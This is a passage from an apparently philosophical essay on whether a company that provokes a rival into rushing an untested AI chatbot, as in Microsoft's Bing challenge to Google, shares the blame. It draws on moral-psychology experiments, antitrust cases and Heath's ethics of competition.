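One person's intent to cause harm does not always make others look less responsible for it. Phillips and Shaw discuss a 2008 study by Lagnado and Channon, in which a woman gives her sick husband an overdose and calls an ambulance, but the ambulance centre ignores the call. Participants did not blame the centre any less when the overdose was deliberate. Phillips and Shaw suggest that this is because the woman wanted her husband to die but had no plan for what the centre would do. A provocateur does plan how the other person will act.

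### Foreseeing, intending and bypassing

*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) came closer to comparing Acme with Dorset. Murray and Lombrozo ran seven experiments with 480 people in each, changing one feature of a story at a time. In one of their six stories, a tourist drops a nut from the top of a skyscraper, and it lands in a cup of coffee below. A businessman jumps up to avoid the hot coffee and knocks over a table, and a man named Cedric falls backwards, hits his head and dies.

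Participants rated both men from 1 to 7 on moral responsibility, free will, blame and causation, and Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings. The table shows the results for versions in which the businessman knows that jumping up will kill Cedric but doesn't jump for that purpose. These versions are the closest match to Google's case, since Google had warnings about Bard but did not want to hurt anyone. The averages cover all six stories, and "tourist" stands for whoever acts first in each.

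| Experiment | What changed about the tourist | Tourist's rating | Businessman's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | He foresees that the businessman will jump up | 3.63 to 4.12 | 3.92 to 4.20 |
| 5 | He intends the jump as well as foreseeing it | 4.45 to 5.43 | 4.02 to 3.59 |
| 6 | He intends the death as well as foreseeing it | 5.74 to 6.30 | 3.59 to 3.74 |
| 7 | He uses a mind-controlling drug instead of hot coffee | 6.10 to 6.50 | 3.56 to 3.22 |

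Experiment 5 gives the best support for premise 4. Intending the businessman's action, rather than merely foreseeing it, raised the tourist's rating by about one point, and by 1.3 points on the question about blame alone. In Experiment 4, foreseeing the action had added only half a point. The businessman's rating fell by less than half a point in Experiment 5, so the two men's combined rating rose. This is more evidence that people do not divide a fixed amount of responsibility.

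Still, the tourist in Experiment 5 has no idea that anyone will die, whereas Acme and Dorset both know that the rival's users will be in danger. The tourist in Experiment 6 does know that Cedric will die, but he intends the businessman's jump in both versions, and only his attitude to the death changes. None of the experiments makes the comparison that premise 4 requires, between someone who intends another person's dangerous act and someone who merely foresees it, when both know the danger. Knowing about the danger might make Dorset look so bad that Acme's intention adds little.

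The tourists' motives differ too. The one who merely foresees the jump is getting rid of a bad nut, while the one who intends it wants to fluster a stranger. Participants may have judged the second tourist more harshly because he was spiteful. If he had wanted the businessman to jump clear of a falling brick, he would have intended the jump just as much, but people would surely have judged him more kindly.

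Murray and Lombrozo's own explanation is that people who intend an outcome control it more reliably. If Romeo wants to reach Juliet and finds a wall in the way, he will look for a way round it, whereas someone merely drifting in her direction would stop. Likewise, if the rival had ignored the launch, Acme would have looked for another way to hurry the rival, perhaps by mocking it in public or poaching its testers, while Dorset would have got on with its own work. The two launches did equal damage this time, but Acme would have done the damage in a wider range of circumstances.

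This may be the best reason for a regulator to worry more about Acme, since it suggests what the company will do next. It is a weaker reason to blame Acme more for what it has already done, just as a burglar's willingness to break a window if the door had been locked is a weak reason to blame him more for opening the door.

Experiment 7 is more relevant to Google. When the businessman intended the death, his responsibility rating fell from 5.42 to 3.63 if the tourist had used a drug that made him want to kill. Murray and Lombrozo call this *bypassing*, because it gets round a person's normal reasoning. It was the only kind of influence that made people, on average, disagree that a man who intended to kill was responsible. Microsoft changed Google's commercial situation but did not bypass its reasoning, so the experiments suggest that most people would still hold Google responsible, even if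 they believed that Microsoft had planned the whole thing.

### Harm through an intermediary

Intending someone else's harmful act may look worse than foreseeing it but better than doing the harm oneself. Neeru Paharia and colleagues studied this in *Dirty work, clean hands* (2009). In one version of a case, a drug company raises the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. In another, it sells the drug to a smaller company, which raises the price to $15. People who read only one version judged the drug company more harshly for raising the price itself, although patients paid more when it sold the drug.

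Phillips and Shaw note that people blame someone less for acting through an intermediary, even if the person blamed knew what the intermediary would do and chose them for that reason. Murray and Lombrozo's explanation also fits this finding. A mob boss who hires a hitman has less control over the killing than one who does it himself, because the hitman might disobey.

So people may judge provocateurs more leniently than the argument for greater blame suggests. They may blame Acme more than Dorset for the rival's haste, but less than they would if Acme had released the untested chatbot itself. If that leniency is a mistake, a company could exploit it by daring others to take risks that it would be ashamed to take itself.

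When Paharia and colleagues showed people both versions together, the verdict reversed, and selling the drug to a company that charged $15 looked worse. The indirect route had apparently made the harm easier to overlook. In most of the other experiments, each participant saw only one version of a story, so we cannot infer from them how people would judge Acme and Dorset side by side.

### From invented people to real companies

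Apart from the drug company, the participants in these experiments judged invented individuals or governments, and they knew from the stories exactly what everyone intended. Nobody has that information about Microsoft. In *Mental states*, a review of research on moral judgement, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) warn that real wrongdoing is often ambiguous and that people may pay less attention to mental states when these are hard to work out. If so, the one-point difference in Experiment 5 could shrink or disappear once people had to infer Acme's aim from a few interviews.

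People also tend to judge harmful side effects to be intentional. In a 2003 experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, the chairman of a company is told that a profitable programme will harm the environment. He approves it, saying that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make money. 82% of participants said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme helped the environment instead, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. Dorset's executives would sound much like this chairman, so many people might conclude that they made their rival rush on purpose, and see little difference between Dorset and Acme.

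Other research suggests why Nadella's remark annoyed people so much. Kupfer and colleagues describe a study in which participants thought worse of the character of a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with his own likeness than of one who asked for a cash bonus. They did not think either request was wrong. Perhaps Nadella's boast about making Google dance makes him seem vain, as the table did the executive. That would be a judgement about his character, and would leave the launch no worse than Dorset's.

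According to the same review, people judge how wrong an action was mainly by what the agent wanted and believed, but their judgements of blame also depend heavily on what happened. If Alexander is right that outcomes make no difference to blame, people's ordinary judgements are unreliable about outcomes, and we can't simply assume they are reliable about intentions.

The ratings also don't settle how we ought to blame people. The participants who read about the drug company gave opposite answers depending on whether they saw one version or both, and those answers can't both be right. To choose between them, we have to consider what the patients paid, what the company knew, and why it sold the drug. Similarly, if most people in a survey blamed Acme more than Dorset, we would have a reason to look for a moral difference between the two companies, but we would still have to find one.

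## The defence that forcing a rival to respond is ordinary competition

Companies often try to make their rivals respond, and customers mostly benefit. So a company may have special permission to intend its rival's response, even if intending someone else's response usually adds to blame. Premise 5 is that this permission does not extend to pressing a rival into conduct that endangers other people.

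### Why markets need firms to press each other

Suppose two farmers sell strawberries at the same market, and both charge so much that they go home with unsold fruit. If one cuts her price, she sells everything, and the other has to cut his price too. They keep cutting prices until neither has any fruit left over, and both make less profit than before. They would have made more by agreeing to keep prices high, but antitrust law generally forbids such agreements.

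In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, the philosopher Joseph Heath describes market competition as a collective action problem that society leaves unsolved on purpose. Fruit farmers who undercut one another are in a prisoner's dilemma, and everyone else benefits because they can't get out of it. Shoppers pay less, less fruit rots, and growers can tell from the price how much fruit people want. Heath points out that the golden rule gives bad results here. Under that rule, a petrol station owner who wouldn't like the station across the street to undercut him would have to keep his own prices up, which nobody wants.

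A defender of Microsoft can make a strong case that provoking Google was ordinary competition. Competition helps the public by forcing firms to respond, so a chief executive who wants his rival to respond wants what makes competition useful. Nadella said he hoped Google would show what it could do, and if Google had answered with a better search engine, its users would have gained. The defender can also point out that if Nadella and Pichai had instead agreed to hold their chatbots back for a year, they might have broken antitrust law.

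### Tea ships, barbers and eggs

Courts have protected aggressive competition for well over a century. In the 1880s a group of shipowners formed an association to keep the tea trade from China to themselves. They gave a 5% rebate to shippers who used only their ships, and a shipper who used any other ship lost the whole year's rebate, according to Casebriefs. When the Mogul Steamship Company sent ships to collect tea, the association sent more ships and undercut Mogul, which sued and lost.

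In *Mogul Steamship Company Limited v McGregor Gow and Co* (1889), Lord Justice Bowen of the Court of Appeal accepted that traders may not use fraud, intimidation or obstruction against each other, but found that the defendant shipowners had done none of these things. They had only fought "to the bitter end a war of competition", and they intended Mogul no more harm than was needed to win all the tea freight for themselves. Bowen thought it would be absurd to let people trade freely but forbid them to do anything that might harm another trader. The House of Lords agreed in 1892. A cartel like this would now be illegal in Britain, but a trader may still deliberately take a rival's business.

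Twenty years after Bowen's judgment, an American court described a limit in *Tuttle v. Buck* (1909). Tuttle, a Minnesota barber, complained that Buck had opened a rival barber shop solely to ruin him. Justice Elliott wrote that winning a rival's customers with lower prices is generally fair. But if a man runs a shop at a loss only to drive a competitor out, and intends to close it once he has succeeded, Elliott wrote that "to call such conduct competition is a perversion of terms." He thought Tuttle should lose because the complaint did not say that Buck was losing money or planned to close. Most of his colleagues disagreed and let the case go ahead.

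Elliott also discussed an old legal maxim that bad motives make a bad act worse but can't make a lawful act wrong. This is close to Scanlon's view that intention affects blame but not permissibility. Elliott thought the maxim was only part of the truth, because a person's purpose sometimes settles whether he has a right to do something. If Tuttle was right about Buck, the shop existed only to hurt Tuttle, and Buck would have had no reason to open it if Tuttle had already left town. Microsoft, by contrast, would still have had good reason to launch the new Bing if Google had left the search business.

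In 1989 seven egg companies asked a court to punish a competitor, Rose Acre Farms of Indiana, partly for what its president had said. Rose Acre had more than doubled its flock to 3.4 million hens in five years and was winning over supermarkets with cheap "specials". Its president, David Rust, visited a competitor and told him, "We are going to run you out of the egg business." The seven companies had sued for predatory pricing, which means selling cheaply to drive competitors out and then charging monopoly prices. A jury awarded them $9.3 million, which would have been tripled to $27.9 million under antitrust law, but the trial judge threw out the verdict.

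In *A.A. Poultry Farms, Inc. v. Rose Acre Farms, Inc.* (1989), Judge Frank Easterbrook upheld the trial judge's decision. He reasoned that predatory pricing makes sense only if the company can later charge enough to recover what it lost. Rose Acre produced about 1% of the country's eggs, and other producers were entering or expanding, so it could never have recovered its losses. Its customers got cheap eggs, and what Rust had wanted made no difference to them.

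Easterbrook also thought hostile talk was poor evidence. Almost every firm wants to take business from its rivals and enjoys doing it, so juries that punish such talk tend to punish the firms that compete hardest. Nadella's remark looks mild by comparison, since he said only that he wanted Google to dance.

Easterbrook's ruling about intent, however, covered only predatory pricing under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The egg companies had also sued under the Robinson-Patman Act, which restricts charging different customers different prices. For that claim, he accepted that a Supreme Court precedent still made intent relevant, but the companies lost because they had not proved that Rose Acre's prices were discriminatory. *Predatory Pricing and the Meaning of Intent* (1993), an article in an antitrust journal, agrees with him that an intent to harm rivals looks just like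 an intent to compete, but points out that his ruling went further than that.

His reasoning also depended on what kind of response Rose Acre was forcing. Shoppers got cheaper eggs if rivals matched its prices, whatever Rust's motives. But they would have had good reason to care about his plan if he had been trying to make rivals stop checking their eggs for salmonella.

### Raising a rival's costs

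A company can also gain by making its rivals' work more expensive. It might persuade suppliers to boycott them, or push for a compulsory product standard that it already meets and they don't. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why this can be a better strategy than predatory pricing. The company doesn't have to lose money now in the hope of making it back later, and it can profit even if its rivals stay in business. Rivals sell less once their costs go up, so the company can immediately raise its price or take a larger share of the market.

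Their model has one dominant firm and many small competitors. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, a strategy that doesn't affect demand pays off when

(rise in competitors' marginal cost) ÷ (1 + *d* ÷ ((1 − *m*) × *s*)) > rise in the firm's own average cost.

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and *m* is the dominant firm's share of the market. When the price rises by 1%, customers buy *d*% less and the small competitors produce *s*% more. The left side is how much the market price rises.

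Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, *d* is 0.5 and *s* is 1. The left side is then half the rise in the competitors' costs. If a strategy costs them an extra $1 per unit, the price rises by 50 cents, and the dominant firm gains as long as its own costs rise by less than 50 cents per unit. Customers pay 50 cents more for no added benefit.

Salop and Scheffman include research races among the ways to raise rivals' costs, and Nadella's hope that AI answers would squeeze Google's margins sounds a lot like this strategy. But Microsoft had only about 3% of the search market, so it was not the dominant firm and could not charge advertisers more just because Google's costs had gone up.

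The new Bing also offered users something they might want. According to Salop and Scheffman, a strategy that raises costs and prices without increasing demand is bad for society overall, but if it also increases demand, the gains have to be weighed against the losses. Most good products raise rivals' costs because rivals have to spend money to match them, and customers benefit from that spending. One way to tell the two kinds of strategy apart is to ask whether the company would still have wanted to go ahead if its rivals' costs had stayed the same. Microsoft probably would have, since it also hoped people would switch to Bing.

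### How badly search needed a challenger

The defence is unusually strong in this case because Google had so little competition. It had nearly 90% of the search market when Nadella testified at its antitrust trial in October 2023, according to Search Engine Land's *Microsoft CEO*. Nadella called the idea that people have a real choice of search engine "bogus". He said most people use their device's default search engine, and that Google had become the default almost everywhere through deals with Apple and others. Microsoft had put $100 billion into Bing and was still a very small player.

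He also told the court that AI could make this "vicious cycle" worse. Publishers had told him that Google was offering to pay for exclusive use of their content, which would leave other search engines with less content to use. According to The Information, he said the publishers' websites would in return appear higher in Google's search results.

Google's lawyer, John Schmidtlein, argued that Microsoft had itself to blame. As Naishadham reported, Schmidtlein questioned Nadella about people who had switched to Google on devices where Bing was the default. Nadella admitted that Bing's share was below 20% even on laptops that ran Microsoft's software with Bing as the default. Most of those users had taken the trouble to switch to Google, presumably because they preferred it.

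Google also argued that chatbots had made search more competitive, while Microsoft's Nadella played down their effect. Both companies stood to gain from what they told the court, so the judge's findings are better evidence.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google held an unlawful monopoly in search and had protected it by paying to be the default. In September 2025 he banned exclusive deals for its search engine and ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors, but he did not make it sell its web browser, Chrome. He wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. He thought AI companies were already better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been for decades, except perhaps Microsoft.

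These rulings support the view that Microsoft's challenge served the public. A monopolist faces little pressure to release a useful invention. Google had safety reasons to hold back its chatbot, but it also had commercial ones, since AI answers threatened its very profitable advertising business. Some of the caution that Microsoft helped to end may have been Google's reluctance to put its own profits at risk.

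But Microsoft deserves only part of the credit, because the newcomers that impressed Mehta included OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had alarmed Google before the new Bing existed. Bing's market share was lower in August 2023 than a year earlier, according to Search Engine Land. The challenge may still have succeeded, since a market leader that fears losing customers may keep them by improving its product. More importantly, Google's monopoly is a reason to want it to have competitors, but not to want it to test its products less. Mehta's remedies were meant to help competitors reach users, and complying with them didn't require anyone to skip safety tests.

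### Training and steroids

Heath accepts that competition permits a lot of behaviour that would be wrong elsewhere, but he thinks the permission has limits, which he illustrates with an example from sport. If one runner trains harder or takes steroids, the others come under pressure to do the same to keep up. But harder training gives spectators better races and usually makes the runners healthier, while steroids seriously damage their health. Microsoft therefore cannot defend itself just by saying that companies always force each other to respond, because a runner on steroids could say the same.

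Heath gives a more harmful example from business. In 1994 doctors in Hungary traced an epidemic of lead poisoning to paprika. Manufacturers had been adding ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead, to improve the spice's colour. Once some did this, others had to follow or lose sales, and the practice became so common that officials ordered all the paprika in the country off the shelves.

Heath concludes that firms shouldn't exploit *market failures*, situations where the pursuit of profit stops serving everyone else. The paprika makers took advantage of customers' inability to see what was in the jar. Other firms take advantage of not having to pay for the harm they do, as when a factory pollutes a river. A company that releases an untested chatbot may be doing both.

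This applies even where the conduct is legal, as releasing a chatbot was in 2023. Lawmakers can't anticipate every way a firm might shift its costs onto other people, and managers usually know best whether they have reduced a cost or just shifted it.

A defender might reply that Google's monopoly was a market failure too, so any new competition in search was an improvement. But Heath cites the theorem of the second best from economics. If a market falls short of perfect competition in one way, making it more competitive in other ways may not improve the outcome. Where customers can't judge how safe a product is, a strong new competitor may lead firms either to make better products or to cut back on safety in ways customers can't see.

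Heath judges whether competition is healthy by firms' tactics, not their motives, so managers may care only about profit. But he also requires, following the philosopher of sport Warren Fraleigh, that competitors' aims at least be consistent with the purpose of the contest. Microsoft's hope of winning users with AI search meets this condition. Acme, the invented company that launched partly to make its rival skip tests, fails it, because that part of its plan works only if the rival's customers get a worse product.

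Heath's ethic also gives a modest reason to dislike Nadella's remark. Heath says a good sport doesn't "rub it in" after winning, and Nadella boasted before he had won.

Endörfer and Larue (2022) argue in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that Heath's approach is too permissive because it fails to rule out significant harms even in a perfectly competitive market. If they are right, firms must do more than avoid market failures, and they have less freedom to provoke each other than Heath allows. Either way, premise 5 looks right about cases like Acme's.

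### Rivals and bystanders

The philosopher Waheed Hussain, in *Pitting People Against Each Other* (2020), worries about how competition affects the way people treat each other. He imagines a physics department with two junior professors. Each will get a permanent job if her own work is good enough, and each has a 50% chance. Then the department changes the rules so that only one of them can stay. Their chances are still 50%, but now every paper one publishes hurts the other's chances, and each has a strong reason to ignore the harm to her colleague. Hussain thinks the department has mistreated them both, even if they remain good friends.

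Hussain's objection doesn't tell us much about whether Microsoft mistreated Google. It concerns institutions that people can't easily leave and that control access to important goods, such as jobs or health care. It also depends on what members of a group owe each other, and two rival companies owe each other far less than colleagues do. Hussain accepts that competition is often good.

One could extend Hussain's argument to the public, though. He thinks all people should care about each other's survival and physical safety. If companies can keep up in an AI race only by neglecting strangers' safety, the race gives them strong reasons not to care. But this is mainly a criticism of governments that allow such a race, since they, unlike Microsoft, can change the rules.

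Hussain also weakens Microsoft's defence by pointing out that a tennis player doesn't have to aim at her opponent's defeat. If she gets every ball back she will win, and the defeat can be a side effect. A company can compete in the same way, by making the best product it can and leaving its rivals to decide how to respond. It may be permitted to want a response, but competing doesn't require it to want one, so Acme can't claim that the market made it hope for a careless response.

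The court cases on competition mostly concerned harm to rivals. As in the street-racing cases, people who never entered the contest have a stronger complaint than those who did. Some chatbot users may have expected mistakes, but that doesn't mean they agreed to them. In an example Heath quotes from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum, someone buying a used car may fully expect the dealer to lie about its defects, but the dealer still has no right to do so.

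But lack of consent can't be the whole objection. If a new factory makes better and cheaper shoes than an old one, workers at the old factory may lose their jobs without having agreed to it. We usually allow this because their loss comes from customers choosing a better deal. An injury from an untested product isn't part of a better deal for anyone. The company has saved the cost of a test, which may be much less than the harm the test would have prevented.

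### Cutting prices, cutting tests and adding tests

Suppose a company successfully provokes its rival into doing one of the following, with made-up figures:

| What the rival does | Effect on the rival | Effect on everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts its price | Loses $5 million | Customers save $5 million | $0 |
| Skips safety tests | Saves $2 million | $5 million more expected harm | −$3 million |
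| Adds safety tests | Spends $2 million | $5 million less expected harm | +$3 million |

The price cut moves money from the rival to its existing customers. It usually also helps people who couldn't afford the product before and can now buy it.

Of the rival's possible responses, only the price cut costs it more than adding tests, and only skipping tests saves it money. So the rival's losses alone don't show whether a provocation is wrong or harms anyone else.

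An AI company might publish the results of its safety tests and publicly dare its competitors to do the same, hoping to embarrass them and take their customers. Its chief executive might even say he can't wait to watch them squirm. Some people would find him obnoxious, but hardly anyone would think the company was more to blame than one that tested its products quietly. Trying to force a rival to respond therefore doesn't in itself increase a firm's blame. Whether it does depends on what the rival is under pressure to do.

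A company can even dare its rivals to be safer as a pretext for hurting them. A large company might call for an expensive certificate that does little to protect anyone, knowing that smaller competitors can't afford it. This would be a case of the general strategy Salop and Scheffman describe, in which a firm raises its rivals' costs.

Price cuts can also be dangerous if a rival can match them only by compromising safety. When an airline lowers its fares, a struggling competitor may spend less on maintenance. We don't normally blame the first airline for this, partly because it can reasonably rely on inspectors to check the planes. Microsoft could not rely on anything similar in February 2023, because no regulator decided whether a chatbot was ready for the public. It therefore had more reason than an airline to think about how its rival would respond.

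Some safety tests are not worth keeping. If a test costs $5 million and prevents only $2 million of harm, dropping it does more good than harm. A monopolist might also use endless testing as an excuse for not releasing a product that threatens its business, and a rival that pushed it to stop would then benefit the public. But a company seldom knows enough about its rival's tests to say which ones are not worth keeping, and it may profit if it guesses wrong. It should have good evidence before it tries to get any of them dropped.

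### Which provocations the defence covers

A company may try to force its rival to lower its prices, improve its product or test it more carefully. It may do this out of greed and boast about it. It may also want to shrink the rival's profits, provided it does so by offering customers something better. These are ordinary aims of competition, and they cover nearly everything Nadella is known to have wanted from Google.

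The defence does not cover a company that tries to make its rival skip worthwhile safety tests. Premise 5 is therefore true, but it counts against Acme much more clearly than against Microsoft. To use it against Microsoft, a critic would need evidence that the company wanted Google to be careless, and Nadella's interviews don't provide it.

That leaves companies that want a legitimate response but can see that a dangerous one is likely. The norms of competition allow them to ignore the harm to their rival's profits, but not the harm to its users. They have to weigh the harm to users against the good their own product will do, and look for ways to reduce that harm. One easy way is to choose the challenge carefully. Nadella said that a race was starting that day, which emphasized speed. He could instead have challenged Google to build the more accurate chatbot, or to let outsiders test both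 companies' products and publish the results. Google would still have been under pressure to respond, but it could have won by taking its time.
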